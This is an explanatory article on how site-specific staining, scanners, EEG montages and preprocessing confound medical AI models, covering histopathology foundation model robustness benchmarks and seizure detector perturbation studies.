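A tissue slide goes through more manual steps than an X-ray, and each laboratory carries them out differently. Staff either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax, and each method leaves its own artefacts. They then dye a thin section with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The colour depends partly on how long they leave the dyes on. The scanner and file compression affect texture, the pattern of brightness from one pixel to the next.

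By 2021, many researchers were training networks to predict mutations, gene activity or survival directly from tissue slides. They often used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 tumour types, and tested their networks on patients from the same hospitals that supplied the training slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer to examine how sharing hospitals between training and testing affected the results.

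The researchers first trained a network to name the hospital that had submitted each slide. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network that received only clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so the recorded differences between patients could not explain the result.

Developers often try to remove such differences with stain normalisation, which shifts a slide's colours towards those of a reference slide. Howard and colleagues tested two normalisation methods and two forms of greyscale conversion. The network's average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 for every cancer and every method. Normalisation reduced some colour differences but had little effect on texture.

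A small experiment showed that a network can use slight colour differences to tell slides apart. The researchers took 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital, picked 23 as targets, and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of varying numbers of the targets by up to 5 percent. When all 23 were altered, the network separated them from the rest perfectly, and greyscale normalisation lowered the AUROC only to 0.934. The researchers also varied how many targets lacked the oestrogen receptor, a biological difference that networks can easily detect. This difference helped the network when the colours were unaltered, but mattered much less once most of the targets had the new colours.

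### Holding out whole hospitals

Many outcomes in TCGA differ between hospitals, so a network can gain by recognising the hospital. Tumour stage, for example, varied by hospital in all six cancers. Howard and colleagues therefore compared two forms of threefold cross-validation. In the standard form, the same hospitals contribute patients to both the training and test sets. In preserved-site cross-validation, all of a hospital's patients go into the same fold. This can leave the folds unbalanced, so a program searches for the allocation of hospitals that minimises

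error = Σ (n − N ÷ 3)²

Here n is the number of patients in a fold who have a particular outcome, N is the number in the whole dataset who have it, and the sum runs over all folds and outcomes. An error of zero means every fold has the same mix of outcomes.

Training and testing on separate hospitals lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069 across 58 patient and tumour features. Networks could predict 56 of the features in the standard test, but 20 of these were no longer clearly predictable when the hospitals were separated.

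| Feature predicted from the slide | AUROC, hospitals shared | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

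Performance can fall because a network can no longer use the hospital as a clue, and also because unfamiliar staining may obscure real signs of disease. In breast cancer, networks could no longer predict ancestry, but they predicted hormone receptor status almost as well as before. Unfamiliar staining should have harmed both predictions, so the ancestry network had probably relied on the hospital. Some of the mutations were rare, and chance may explain part of the fall in performance for those.

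The University of Chicago provided a more direct check because it was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained partly on Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry there more often than networks trained without them. But only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry, and the significance test treated 2,206 image tiles as independent.

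### Nearest neighbours in foundation models

Foundation models seemed likely to reduce the problem because developers pretrain them on far more slides than a single diagnostic study can collect. A pathology foundation model converts a small image tile into a list of numbers, called features, which a simpler model uses to make a diagnosis. The foundation model is usually pretrained without diagnoses, partly by learning to produce similar features for different crops of the same tile. These crops share a stain and a scanner as well as tissue, so this training does little to make the features independent of the recording conditions, although developers randomly vary the colours to reduce that dependence.

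Earlier networks still carried the signature after training on tissue. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks of the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs identified the hospital with 70 percent accuracy, compared with more than 86 percent for features from a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA. If the hospitals contributed different types of cancer, that could explain part of the increase.

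In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres in TCGA. For each tile they found the 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the tiles with the most similar features. They then added up the counts for all tiles to calculate a robustness index:

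R = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre

An index above 1 means that cancer type influences the features more than the medical centre does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74. A logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre with 99.3 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0 percent. Each slide supplied ten tiles, which share both cancer type and centre. These shared tiles count in both the numerator and the denominator and move the ratio towards 1, so the index probably understates the differences between models.

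These results show that the features encode the centre, but not that a diagnosis depends on it. De Jong and colleagues therefore studied the errors of a classifier that gives each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no effect, about 20 percent of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest of these neighbours did. Logistic regression also tended to misclassify the tiles that this classifier got wrong because of the centre, though some of those tiles may simply have been hard to classify.

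### PathoROB and the amount of training data

BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute, developed a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with the company Aignostics and other partners. It contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tissue and cancer types. The researchers balanced classes and centres when they selected the tiles, so that the centre alone would not predict the class.

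*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives the formula for PathoROB's robustness index, which differs from de Jong and colleagues' ratio. It leaves out neighbours that match a tile on both class and centre, or on neither:

RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. Suppose a tile has 50 neighbours, of which 20 match it on both class and centre, 10 on class only, 15 on centre only and 5 on neither. The earlier ratio is 30 ÷ 35, or 0.86, while PathoROB's index is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40. When class and centre have equal influence, the earlier ratio is 1 and PathoROB's index is 0.5.

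*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models tested on PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

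Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) list the scores of six earlier models beside that of their own, developed at the company Caris Life Sciences.

| Model | Pretraining slides | Breast cancer lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Several organs (TCGA) | Oesophagus | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.861 |
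| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | 0.645 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.399 | 0.738 | 0.754 | 0.630 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 | 0.598 |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

The six earlier models rank in the order of their slide counts. HERO is an exception. It has the highest index, although its slides all came from one laboratory and numbered less than a fifth of Virchow2's. Li and colleagues limited how many tiles of each common tissue pattern entered the training set, so that rarer patterns made up more of it. This may have raised HERO's index, but HERO also differs from the other models in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

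The Camelyon column varies most. Its tiles come from five Dutch centres and are classed as tissue with or without metastases. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's features for them. Tiles from the three centres with the same type of scanner formed one group, and tiles from each of the other two centres, which used other scanners, formed their own. This points to the scanner more than the stain, although each of those two scanners belonged to a different laboratory.

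Features that identify the slide a tile came from do not always give poor predictions, as the work on chest X-rays had already suggested. Ebbert and Della Corte used features from seven foundation models to grade prostate cancer in tiles from nine slides, each from a different patient. All nine slides came from Radboud in the Netherlands, so the benchmark tests for the signatures of individual slides, not hospitals. Features from HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, identified the slide with 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 11 percent. They had the highest accuracy of the seven both at this and at grading unseen slides, where they reached 60 percent. Virchow2's features identified the slide less often (81 percent), but their grading accuracy was only 47 percent. Nine slides are too few to rank the models reliably.

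### Correcting the colours, the features and the model

Stain normalisation was useful in TCGA even though it did not hide which hospital a slide came from. When Howard and colleagues trained and tested models on different hospitals, 36 percent of the predictable features became undetectable without normalisation, compared with 17.5 percent with the best method.

Batch correction adjusts a model's features instead of the image, using statistics from each hospital to align its features with those from the others. Like domain adaptation, it can remove signs of disease along with the hospital's signature. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the centre's influence afterwards without introducing bias. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not eliminate the loss of performance between the centres in PathoROB.

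Another approach is to include slides with varied staining in training. Chai and colleagues' conventional network did badly on other laboratories' stains, but they found some foundation models, particularly UNI2, Virchow and TITAN, encouragingly robust. These models were more robust when the training set included a few such slides.

SPECTRA, the contrastive method from November 2026, changes the foundation model itself. It uses a public dataset, PLISM, whose makers stained adjacent sections of 46 tissue types with 13 protocols and scanned every section on seven machines. This gives 91 versions of each of 16,278 tissue locations. SPECTRA's developers kept two scanners and three stains out of training.

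At each training step, the program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. For each tile in the first combination, the model has to find the tile from the same location among the 900 in the second. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so only the tissue can identify the right one. Apart from a weighting for similar tissue, the loss for tile i is

loss = −ln[e^(sᵢᵢ ÷ 0.07) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ ÷ 0.07)]

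where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of tile i in the first combination and tile j in the second. The loss falls as the matching pair becomes more similar than the other 899 pairs. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, fewer than 5 percent of the number in the original model.

All seven models the developers tested improved on PathoROB. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.470 to 0.836, UNI2-h from 0.757 to 0.907 and Virchow2 from 0.861 to 0.909. The developers had also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Better evidence comes from 38 slide classification tasks that they did not use for that choice, where the average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

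Calibration worsened in four of the seven models. On one TCGA classification dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five percentage points on average. The models may have lost a shortcut that worked in TCGA, or useful information about the tissue, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv had reported similar gains for ten models in July 2026, with the average index rising from 0.72 to 0.87. As of September, their preprint did not describe the training method, so other researchers could not reproduce it.

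### A prostate model and a lung model at other hospitals

A diagnostic model with a better robustness index may still fail in another laboratory. Two recent studies tested directly whether finished models work elsewhere. Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Holes*, trained a network on 640 biopsy slides from Sweden and Norway to detect cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern in prostate cancer. The pattern indicates a poor prognosis and rules out monitoring the cancer instead of treating it. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, used 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York to train EAGLE, which predicts whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The presence of this mutation determines the first choice of drug.

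| Model | Source of test slides | Scanned slides | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Stockholm and Stavanger (internal) | 261 | 0.97 | 92% | 93% |
| Prostate | Aichi, Japan | 73 | 0.92 | 100% | 49% |
| Prostate | Lodz, Poland | 137 | 0.89 | 89% | 67% |
| Prostate | Synlab, Switzerland | 56 | 0.95 | 73% | 96% |
| Prostate | All external | 266 | 0.90 | 90% | 70% |
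| Lung | Memorial Sloan Kettering (internal) | 1,742 | 0.847 | – | – |
| Lung | Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 794 | 0.870–0.884 | – | – |
| Lung | TCGA | 519 | 0.860 | – | – |
| Lung | Gothenburg, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 | – | – |
| Lung | Munich, Germany | 76 | 0.808 | – | – |
| Lung | All external | 1,484 | 0.870 | – | – |

The prostate model's external sensitivity barely changed overall, but with the same threshold of 0.5, it raised too many false alarms in Japan and Poland and missed more cases in Switzerland. The Swiss figure is uncertain because only 11 slides there were positive. If the pattern is real, no single new threshold would suit all three laboratories.

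Szolnoky and colleagues attribute the loss of specificity partly to how they selected slides. Pathologists first picked slides that looked cribriform, and an expert then relabelled a sample of them. The slides the expert rejected became unusually difficult negatives. In support of this, the expert had marked 38 percent of the false alarms as borderline, compared with 14 percent of the correctly cleared slides. But the researchers describe this selection for the Norwegian, Polish and Swiss slides, not the Japanese ones, where specificity was lowest.

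The researchers also point out that a different expert labelled each of the three external sets. Differences between the experts cannot explain the Polish result, because the same person labelled those slides and the training slides. Differences in staining or patients may therefore have contributed. The model's answers agreed closely on scans of the same Stockholm slides made with four manufacturers' scanners. This is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar equipment, since the training set already included repeat scans from the same Stockholm trial.

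The lung model's overall external AUROC was slightly higher than its internal one. But more than half of the 1,484 scans behind that figure came from Mount Sinai, where the researchers counted many slides two or three times, once for each scanner. The lower results in Gothenburg and Munich had little influence on the overall figure. Those two results are also imprecise. If a quarter of the Gothenburg slides had the mutation, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.12 either side of Gothenburg's AUROC of 0.772.

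Case mix could also explain the lower results, since the AUROC at Memorial Sloan Kettering was 0.90 for samples from the original tumour but 0.75 for samples from metastases.

Although the AUROC at Mount Sinai was similar on all three scanners, individual scores changed. Scores from the Philips scanner had a correlation of about 0.83 with those from each of the other two. This matters because Campanella and colleagues propose skipping a rapid genetic test when the model's score is extremely low or high. They chose their most cautious thresholds, 0.004 and 0.999, using patients from Memorial Sloan Kettering. They then ran the model there alongside routine care, without affecting treatment, and its AUROC was 0.890. This was a temporal validation, so it does not show whether the thresholds would work with another laboratory's stains or scanners. SPECTRA's developers cite a study in which scanning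 the same slides on different devices left the AUROC largely stable but changed the calibration.

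## How electrodes, reference and amplifier enter an EEG model

An EEG channel records the voltage between two points on the head. The signal depends on which points the hospital compares, the brain, the electrodes and the amplifier, so two hospitals can record the same kind of seizure and store quite different numbers.

Most hospitals place the electrodes according to the international 10-20 system. *The Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus* (Ferrell, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) describes its 21 positions, which lie 10 or 20 percent of the distance across the head from one another. Letters give the region: Fp for the forehead, F for frontal, C for central, T for temporal, P for parietal, O for occipital and A for the ears. Odd numbers are on the left, even numbers on the right, and z marks the midline, so T3 is on the left side of the head and Cz is at the top. Many seizure detectors use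 the 19 electrodes that are not on the ears.

In a referential (or unipolar) montage, each channel is the difference between one electrode and a shared reference, such as one ear or both ears linked. A common-average montage uses the mean of all the electrodes as the reference. In a bipolar montage, each channel is the difference between two neighbouring electrodes. Amplifiers usually store referential signals. Software forms the bipolar channels when a neurologist views them, because subtracting neighbours removes noise they share.

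### The same brain signal in different montages

Suppose brain activity under electrode T3 raises the voltage there by 80 microvolts (µV), at the neighbouring electrodes F7 and T5 by 20 µV each, and at the left ear by 30 µV, all measured against a distant neutral point. For simplicity, the average covers only five electrodes.

| Electrode | Actual voltage | Against the left ear | Against the average |
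|---|---|---|---|
| Fp1 | 0 | −30 | −24 |
| F7 | 20 | −10 | −4 |
| T3 | 80 | 50 | 56 |
| T5 | 20 | −10 | −4 |
| O1 | 0 | −30 | −24 |

The bipolar channels from front to back are:

| Channel | Voltage |
|---|---|
| Fp1–F7 | −20 |
| F7–T3 | −60 |
| T3–T5 | +60 |
| T5–O1 | +20 |

The common-average montage has one large positive value, at T3, while the bipolar montage has two large values of opposite sign. Neurologists use this reversal to locate the source. A network trained on one montage would have to recognise a different pattern in the other.

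Average and bipolar references remove activity that is equal at all electrodes. If the voltage rises by 80 µV at all five electrodes, the average and bipolar channels all stay at zero, while a reference that the activity does not reach would give 80 µV in every channel. *Clinically Calibrated Machine Learning Benchmarks for Large-Scale Multi-Disorder EEG Classification* (2025) uses bipolar channels because they suppress noise common to both electrodes, but the subtraction also suppresses brain activity common to both.

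Montage also determines how many channels an artefact affects. If a loose Fp1 electrode adds 190 µV in a 19-electrode recording, the common average rises by 10 µV, so every other channel falls by 10 µV. In a typical bipolar montage, only the two channels that include Fp1 change.

### Three public collections

Much seizure detection research relies on a few public collections. *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010) describes recordings of 22 patients at Children's Hospital Boston whose seizures could not be controlled with medication. Doctors took the patients off their medication and monitored them for up to several days to decide whether surgery might help. The collection gained another case in December 2010.

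Public EEG data were still scarce in 2016, and one European collection of 30 patients cost €3,000. Obeid and Picone (2016), in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus*, released 14 years of ordinary hospital recordings from Philadelphia, which their team had copied from more than 1,500 CD-ROMs. They argued that small collections had held the field back and that programs needed varied data to cope with different conditions. Shah, von Weltin and colleagues (2018), in *The Temple University Hospital Seizure Detection Corpus*, describe a subset in which seizures are marked. They note that high scores on CHB-MIT had not reflected clinical performance.

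Detti (2020), in *Siena Scalp EEG Database*, added recordings of 14 adults from an Italian hospital.

| | CHB-MIT | Temple | Siena |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2010 | By 2016 | 2020 |
| Patients | 22, aged 1.5 to 22, plus one later case | 10,874 in 2016, from infants to people over 90 | 14, aged 20 to 71 |
| Device | Not stated | Mostly Natus NicoletOne until 2019 | EB Neuro and Natus Quantum LTM |
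| Stored montage | Almost all bipolar | Referential, mostly average or linked ears | Referential |
| Samples per second | 256 | 250 for 87%; otherwise 256, 400 or 512 | 512 |
| Mains frequency | 60 Hz | 60 Hz | 50 Hz |

*Recent Advances in the TUH EEG Corpus* (Buckwalter, Chhin and colleagues, 2021) reports that by December 2021 the Temple collection had more than 5,000 subscribers and was gaining about 35 a week. This popularity makes independent testing harder. In *RobustSeiz* (2026), Mohammadi and Zarei wanted to test four detectors on three collections, but could use only eight of the twelve combinations. They ruled out two because the detector had been trained on the collection, and two because the montages were incompatible. A fourth collection, SeizeIT1, was no longer available because its ethical approval had expired.

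Channel order can vary even within one collection, so a program must read the channel labels. Ferrell and colleagues count more than 40 channel configurations at Temple and warn that software often wrongly assumes a fixed order. In PhysioNet's *Siena Scalp EEG Database 1.0.0*, channel 7 is T3 for patient PN00 but T5 for patient PN14, whose T3 is channel 39. A program that took channel 7 as T3 for both patients would give the network a signal from the wrong part of PN14's head.

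Dan and colleagues proposed a common format for EEG data, with 19 electrodes in a fixed order, a common-average reference and 256 samples a second. They recommend that the original recording also have at least 256 samples a second, but most of Temple's recordings fall slightly below that rate. The format removes differences in layout, but it cannot undo the effects of the electrodes and amplifier on the signal.

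### Average reference and linked ears at Temple

About 47 percent of Temple's recordings use an average reference and 44 percent use linked ears. *An Analysis of Two Common Reference Points for EEGs* (López, Gross and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the choice of reference affects a seizure detector. The detector was a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for sequences, with 44 training and 10 test recordings for each reference, all from different patients. The table gives the detection rate.

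| Trained on | Tested on linked ears | Tested on average reference |
|---|---|---|
| Linked ears | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Average reference | 55.9% | 61.4% |
| Both | 68.6% | 68.3% |

Each single-reference model did about four to six points worse on recordings that used the other reference. However, the linked-ears model also beat the average-reference model on average-reference recordings. The two training sets must therefore have differed in something besides the reference, such as how clear their seizures were. Ten test recordings are also too few for firm conclusions. López and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean of each feature, a standard way to correct for different microphones in speech recognition, but this made performance worse in all but one case.

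In principle, bipolar channels solve the problem, because the reference r cancels:

(v₁ − r) − (v₂ − r) = v₁ − v₂

When two EEG channels share a reference, subtracting one from the other cancels it, however the brain and scalp conduct signals. López and colleagues suggest that the cancellation fails in practice because this conduction is nonlinear, but if two sets of bipolar recordings still differ, the cause is more likely to be the patients, the wards or the equipment.

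### Why 18 differences cannot restore 19 electrodes

Seizure detectors often use a bipolar montage called the double banana, after the shape of its chains on the head. Two chains on each side run from the forehead to the back of the head, and a short one follows the midline. *EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Detection Dataset (CHSZ)*, a further public collection, lists its 18 channels:

| Chain | Channels |
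|---|---|
| Left, inner | Fp1–F3, F3–C3, C3–P3, P3–O1 |
| Left, outer | Fp1–F7, F7–T3, T3–T5, T5–O1 |
| Right, inner | Fp2–F4, F4–C4, C4–P4, P4–O2 |
| Right, outer | Fp2–F8, F8–T4, T4–T6, T6–O2 |
| Midline | Fz–Cz, Cz–Pz |

Let x be the list of the 19 electrode voltages at one moment and B the list of the 18 bipolar voltages. The conversion is

B = Ax

where A is a table of numbers with 18 rows and 19 columns. Each row has a 1 for the first electrode of a channel, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. This conversion is exact, so any recording with all 19 electrodes can supply a bipolar detector.

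The reverse conversion is impossible. The two left chains start and end at the same electrodes, so their channels must have the same sum:

(Fp1 − F3) + (F3 − C3) + (C3 − P3) + (P3 − O1) = (Fp1 − F7) + (F7 − T3) + (T3 − T5) + (T5 − O1)

Both sides equal Fp1 − O1, so any seven of these eight channels determine the eighth, and the same holds on the right. *MontageFlow* (2026) derives these two constraints for a 16-channel version without the midline, and notes that a network that generates artificial EEG may violate them. With the midline included, A has rank 18 − 2 = 16, which is the number of channels that carry independent information.

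Sixteen independent equations cannot determine 19 unknown voltages. The montage divides the electrodes into three groups, with eight on the left, eight on the right and three on the midline, and no channel connects one group to another. If all eight left electrodes rise by 10 µV, every bipolar channel stays the same. The channels therefore leave an unknown offset for each group, a, b and c.

A common-average reference adds one equation, because the 19 voltages must then sum to zero:

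8a + 8b + 3c = 0

This still leaves many solutions. For example, adding 5 µV to the left side and subtracting 5 µV from the right satisfies it. Mohammadi and Zarei prove the general result, which kept them from testing two of their detectors on CHB-MIT. Those detectors need signals from 19 separate electrodes, and CHB-MIT provides only differences between electrodes.

Other bipolar montages lose less information. *Nested Deep Learning Model Towards A Foundation Model for Brain Signal Data* (2024) lists the 22-channel montage common in work on Temple data, which Ferrell and colleagues also call the double banana. It omits Fz and Pz and adds a chain from ear to ear across the top of the head. Because this chain joins the left and right sides, the 22 channels have a rank of 18 for their 19 electrodes, and knowing the average voltage would be enough to recover the voltage at every electrode.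 A model built for one double banana cannot simply take the other as input, because their channels differ.

An EEG recording can be changed from one reference to another by subtraction. Subtracting the Cz channel from every channel makes Cz the reference, and subtracting the mean of all channels from each one gives the common average reference. *Impact of the reference choice on scalp EEG connectivity estimation* (2018) writes these changes as matrix multiplications.

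### From the scalp to the network's input

An EEG signal can first be distorted where the electrode touches the skin. The voltage may drift slowly as gel dries or the patient sweats or moves, and an electrode may come off entirely. If T3 comes off in a referential recording, its channel may read zero. The bipolar channels F7–T3 and T3–T5 then become F7 and −T5, so both still look active although the electrode they share has failed.

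The amplifier or export software then filters the signal. A high-pass filter removes slow waves, a low-pass filter removes fast ones, and a band-pass filter does both. CHSZ was released with frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 50 Hz already filtered out, and later users cannot recover them. Researchers usually add their own filters. For Temple data, *Bayesian Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with noisy labels* keeps 1.6 to 30 Hz and cuts off values more than two standard deviations from the mean. A 1 Hz rhythm would survive in CHSZ but would be much weaker after this processing.

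A file can contain frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. The rate also determines how many samples each wave spans. A 10 Hz wave takes about 26 samples per cycle at 256 samples a second and 51 at 512. Each filter in a convolutional network covers a fixed number of samples, so if a network trained at 256 received a Siena file at its original 512, a 10 Hz wave would look like a 5 Hz wave. Resampling corrects the time scale but cannot restore frequencies that the original device never recorded.

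Mains wiring adds a hum to EEG recordings at 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. A notch filter removes only a narrow band around one frequency, so a 60 Hz notch leaves the 50 Hz hum in European recordings. Resampling to 100 samples a second without first removing the hum turns a 60 Hz wave into a false 40 Hz wave, which is within the range that many detectors use.

Finally, many programs rescale each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that recordings with different amplitudes become comparable. Both brain activity and noise contribute to the standard deviation, so noise that a later filter removes can still change the amplitude of the brain signal.

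### Seventeen simulated changes to the recording

Comparisons between hospitals cannot separate these effects, because the patients differ too. In September 2026, Mohammadi and Zarei therefore altered recordings from the three collections and tested four detectors, which prepare their input in different ways, on both the original and altered versions. The patients and seizures stayed the same, so only the alteration could change the result.

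| Detector | Input | Filtering | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 19 electrodes | 0.5–120 Hz, with notches at 1 and 60 Hz | By standard deviation, before filtering |
| EEGNet | 18 bipolar channels | 0.5–40 Hz | By standard deviation, after filtering |
| EEGWaveNet | 18 bipolar channels | Removes frequencies above 64 Hz | None |
| EventNet | 19 electrodes | None | None |

The researchers simulated 17 changes in the recording environment. They added three band-pass filters, removed two pairs of electrodes, resampled the data to three lower rates and back, stored it at three coarser resolutions, and added three strengths of contact noise and three forms of slow drift. They applied each change before the detector's own processing and left the detectors unchanged.

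Mohammadi and Zarei estimated uncertainty by drawing 2,000 random samples of patients and comparing the original and altered recordings within each sample, which cancels most differences between patients. On Temple, the 95 percent interval for SeizureTransformer's F1 was 0.27 wide, but the interval for the change in F1 caused by an extra 0.5–40 Hz filter was 0.08 wide, from −0.11 to −0.03.

The table shows the change in event F1 on Temple for ten of the settings. The original Temple scores ranged from 0.36 for EEGWaveNet to 0.71 for EventNet.

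| Change | SeizureTransformer | EEGNet | EEGWaveNet | EventNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra 0.5–40 Hz filter | −0.07 | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Extra 1–40 Hz filter | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Resampled to 100 per second and back | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Resampled to 50 per second and back | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Electrodes T3 and T4 lost | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
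| Electrodes O1 and O2 lost | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Regular 0.2 Hz drift | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Contact noise, 50 µV peak | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Contact noise, 100 µV peak | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Contact noise, 200 µV peak | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.33 |

Across all eight combinations of detector and collection, 34 of the 136 comparisons showed a loss of at least 0.02 with an interval entirely below zero. Some of the other combinations already scored too low to lose much. For example, EEGWaveNet's F1 on Siena was only 0.08 before any change, so its small losses there are not evidence of robustness.

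Resampling to 100 or 200 samples a second and back changed F1 by at most about 0.02. Resampling to 50, which removes everything above 25 Hz, was also harmless in most combinations, but EEGNet's F1 fell by 0.16 on Siena. Storing the data at 12 bits instead of 16 made practically no difference.

In a separate set of noise tests, a 50 Hz notch filter changed no F1 score by more than 0.04, and adding weak 60 Hz hum along with the filter had just as little effect. But EventNet has no filter to remove strong hum, and its sensitivity on Temple fell from 0.64 to 0.49 when the researchers added hum as large as the EEG itself.

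### How contact noise makes a seizure look small

The largest losses came from contact noise, which the researchers simulated as a slow, random drift in voltage, mostly below 1 Hz. At the strongest setting, SeizureTransformer detected 19 of the 340 seizures in the Temple recordings, compared with 195 without the added noise, so its sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.06. False alarms also fell, from 16.7 to 0.8 a day, so staff would have noticed only that there were fewer alarms.

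The rescaling step explains much of this. Let s be the EEG signal in a channel, with variance σₛ², and n the noise, with variance σₙ². If they are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the channel is √(σₛ² + σₙ²). The program subtracts the channel's mean, m, and divides by this standard deviation:

rescaled channel = (s + n − m) ÷ √(σₛ² + σₙ²)

The detector's filter then removes most of the noise, but the EEG remains divided by the larger number. Without noise, the program would have divided it by σₛ alone. The gain g is the ratio of the EEG's new size to its usual size:

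g = σₛ ÷ √(σₛ² + σₙ²) = (1 + σₙ²/σₛ²)^(−1/2)

For example, if the EEG has a standard deviation of 30 µV and the noise 40 µV, the channel's standard deviation is 50 µV and the gain is 0.6. A 90 µV seizure wave then reaches the network as 1.8 instead of the usual 3.0. Because the network learned to recognize seizures at their usual size, it may classify the smaller wave as background.

Mohammadi and Zarei measured the gain on 12 Temple recordings. The table gives the median gain across channels and the sensitivity on all the Temple test recordings.

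| Peak noise | SeizureTransformer gain | SeizureTransformer sensitivity | EEGNet gain | EEGNet sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 50 µV | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 100 µV | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 200 µV | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Doubling the noise amplitude quadruples its variance. The formula therefore predicts that SeizureTransformer's gain of 0.49 at 100 µV will fall to 0.27 at 200 µV, which matches the measured value. EEGNet had a lower gain at each level and lost more sensitivity. Its bipolar input probably contributed, because subtracting one electrode's signal from another's removes the EEG they share but doubles the variance of noise that is independent at each electrode.

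The test with a regular 0.2 Hz drift also supports the explanation. EEGNet filters out the drift before rescaling, and its results hardly changed. SeizureTransformer rescales first, so the drift increased the divisor and shrank the EEG. The detector's false alarms fell from 16.7 to 3.2 a day, and its sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Here the smaller signal improved F1 because it removed far more false alarms than correct detections.

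The same mechanism may explain why an extra filter caused so many false alarms. Removing slow waves before rescaling lowers the standard deviation, so rescaling makes the remaining EEG larger. The 1–40 Hz filter raised SeizureTransformer's false alarms from 16.7 to 87.8 a day and its sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.67. It raised EEGNet's false alarms from 28.0 to 87.6 a day. The researchers did not report gains for this test, so this explanation is an inference.

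Rescaling does not explain every failure. EventNet does not rescale its input, yet contact noise of 200 µV reduced its sensitivity from 0.64 to 0.24. Large slow waves must have interfered with its detections in some other way. EEGWaveNet, which also does not rescale, kept its sensitivity but produced more false alarms.

Mohammadi and Zarei recommend filtering before rescaling, and using a measure of spread that extreme values affect less than the standard deviation. EEGNet already filters first, but its results show that the order alone is not enough. Its filter starts at 0.5 Hz and the noise extends to about 1 Hz, so some of the noise gets through. Raising the cutoff to 1 Hz would remove more of it, but the developers would then need to retrain the network on data filtered the same way.

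### A filter that improved a detector in Siena

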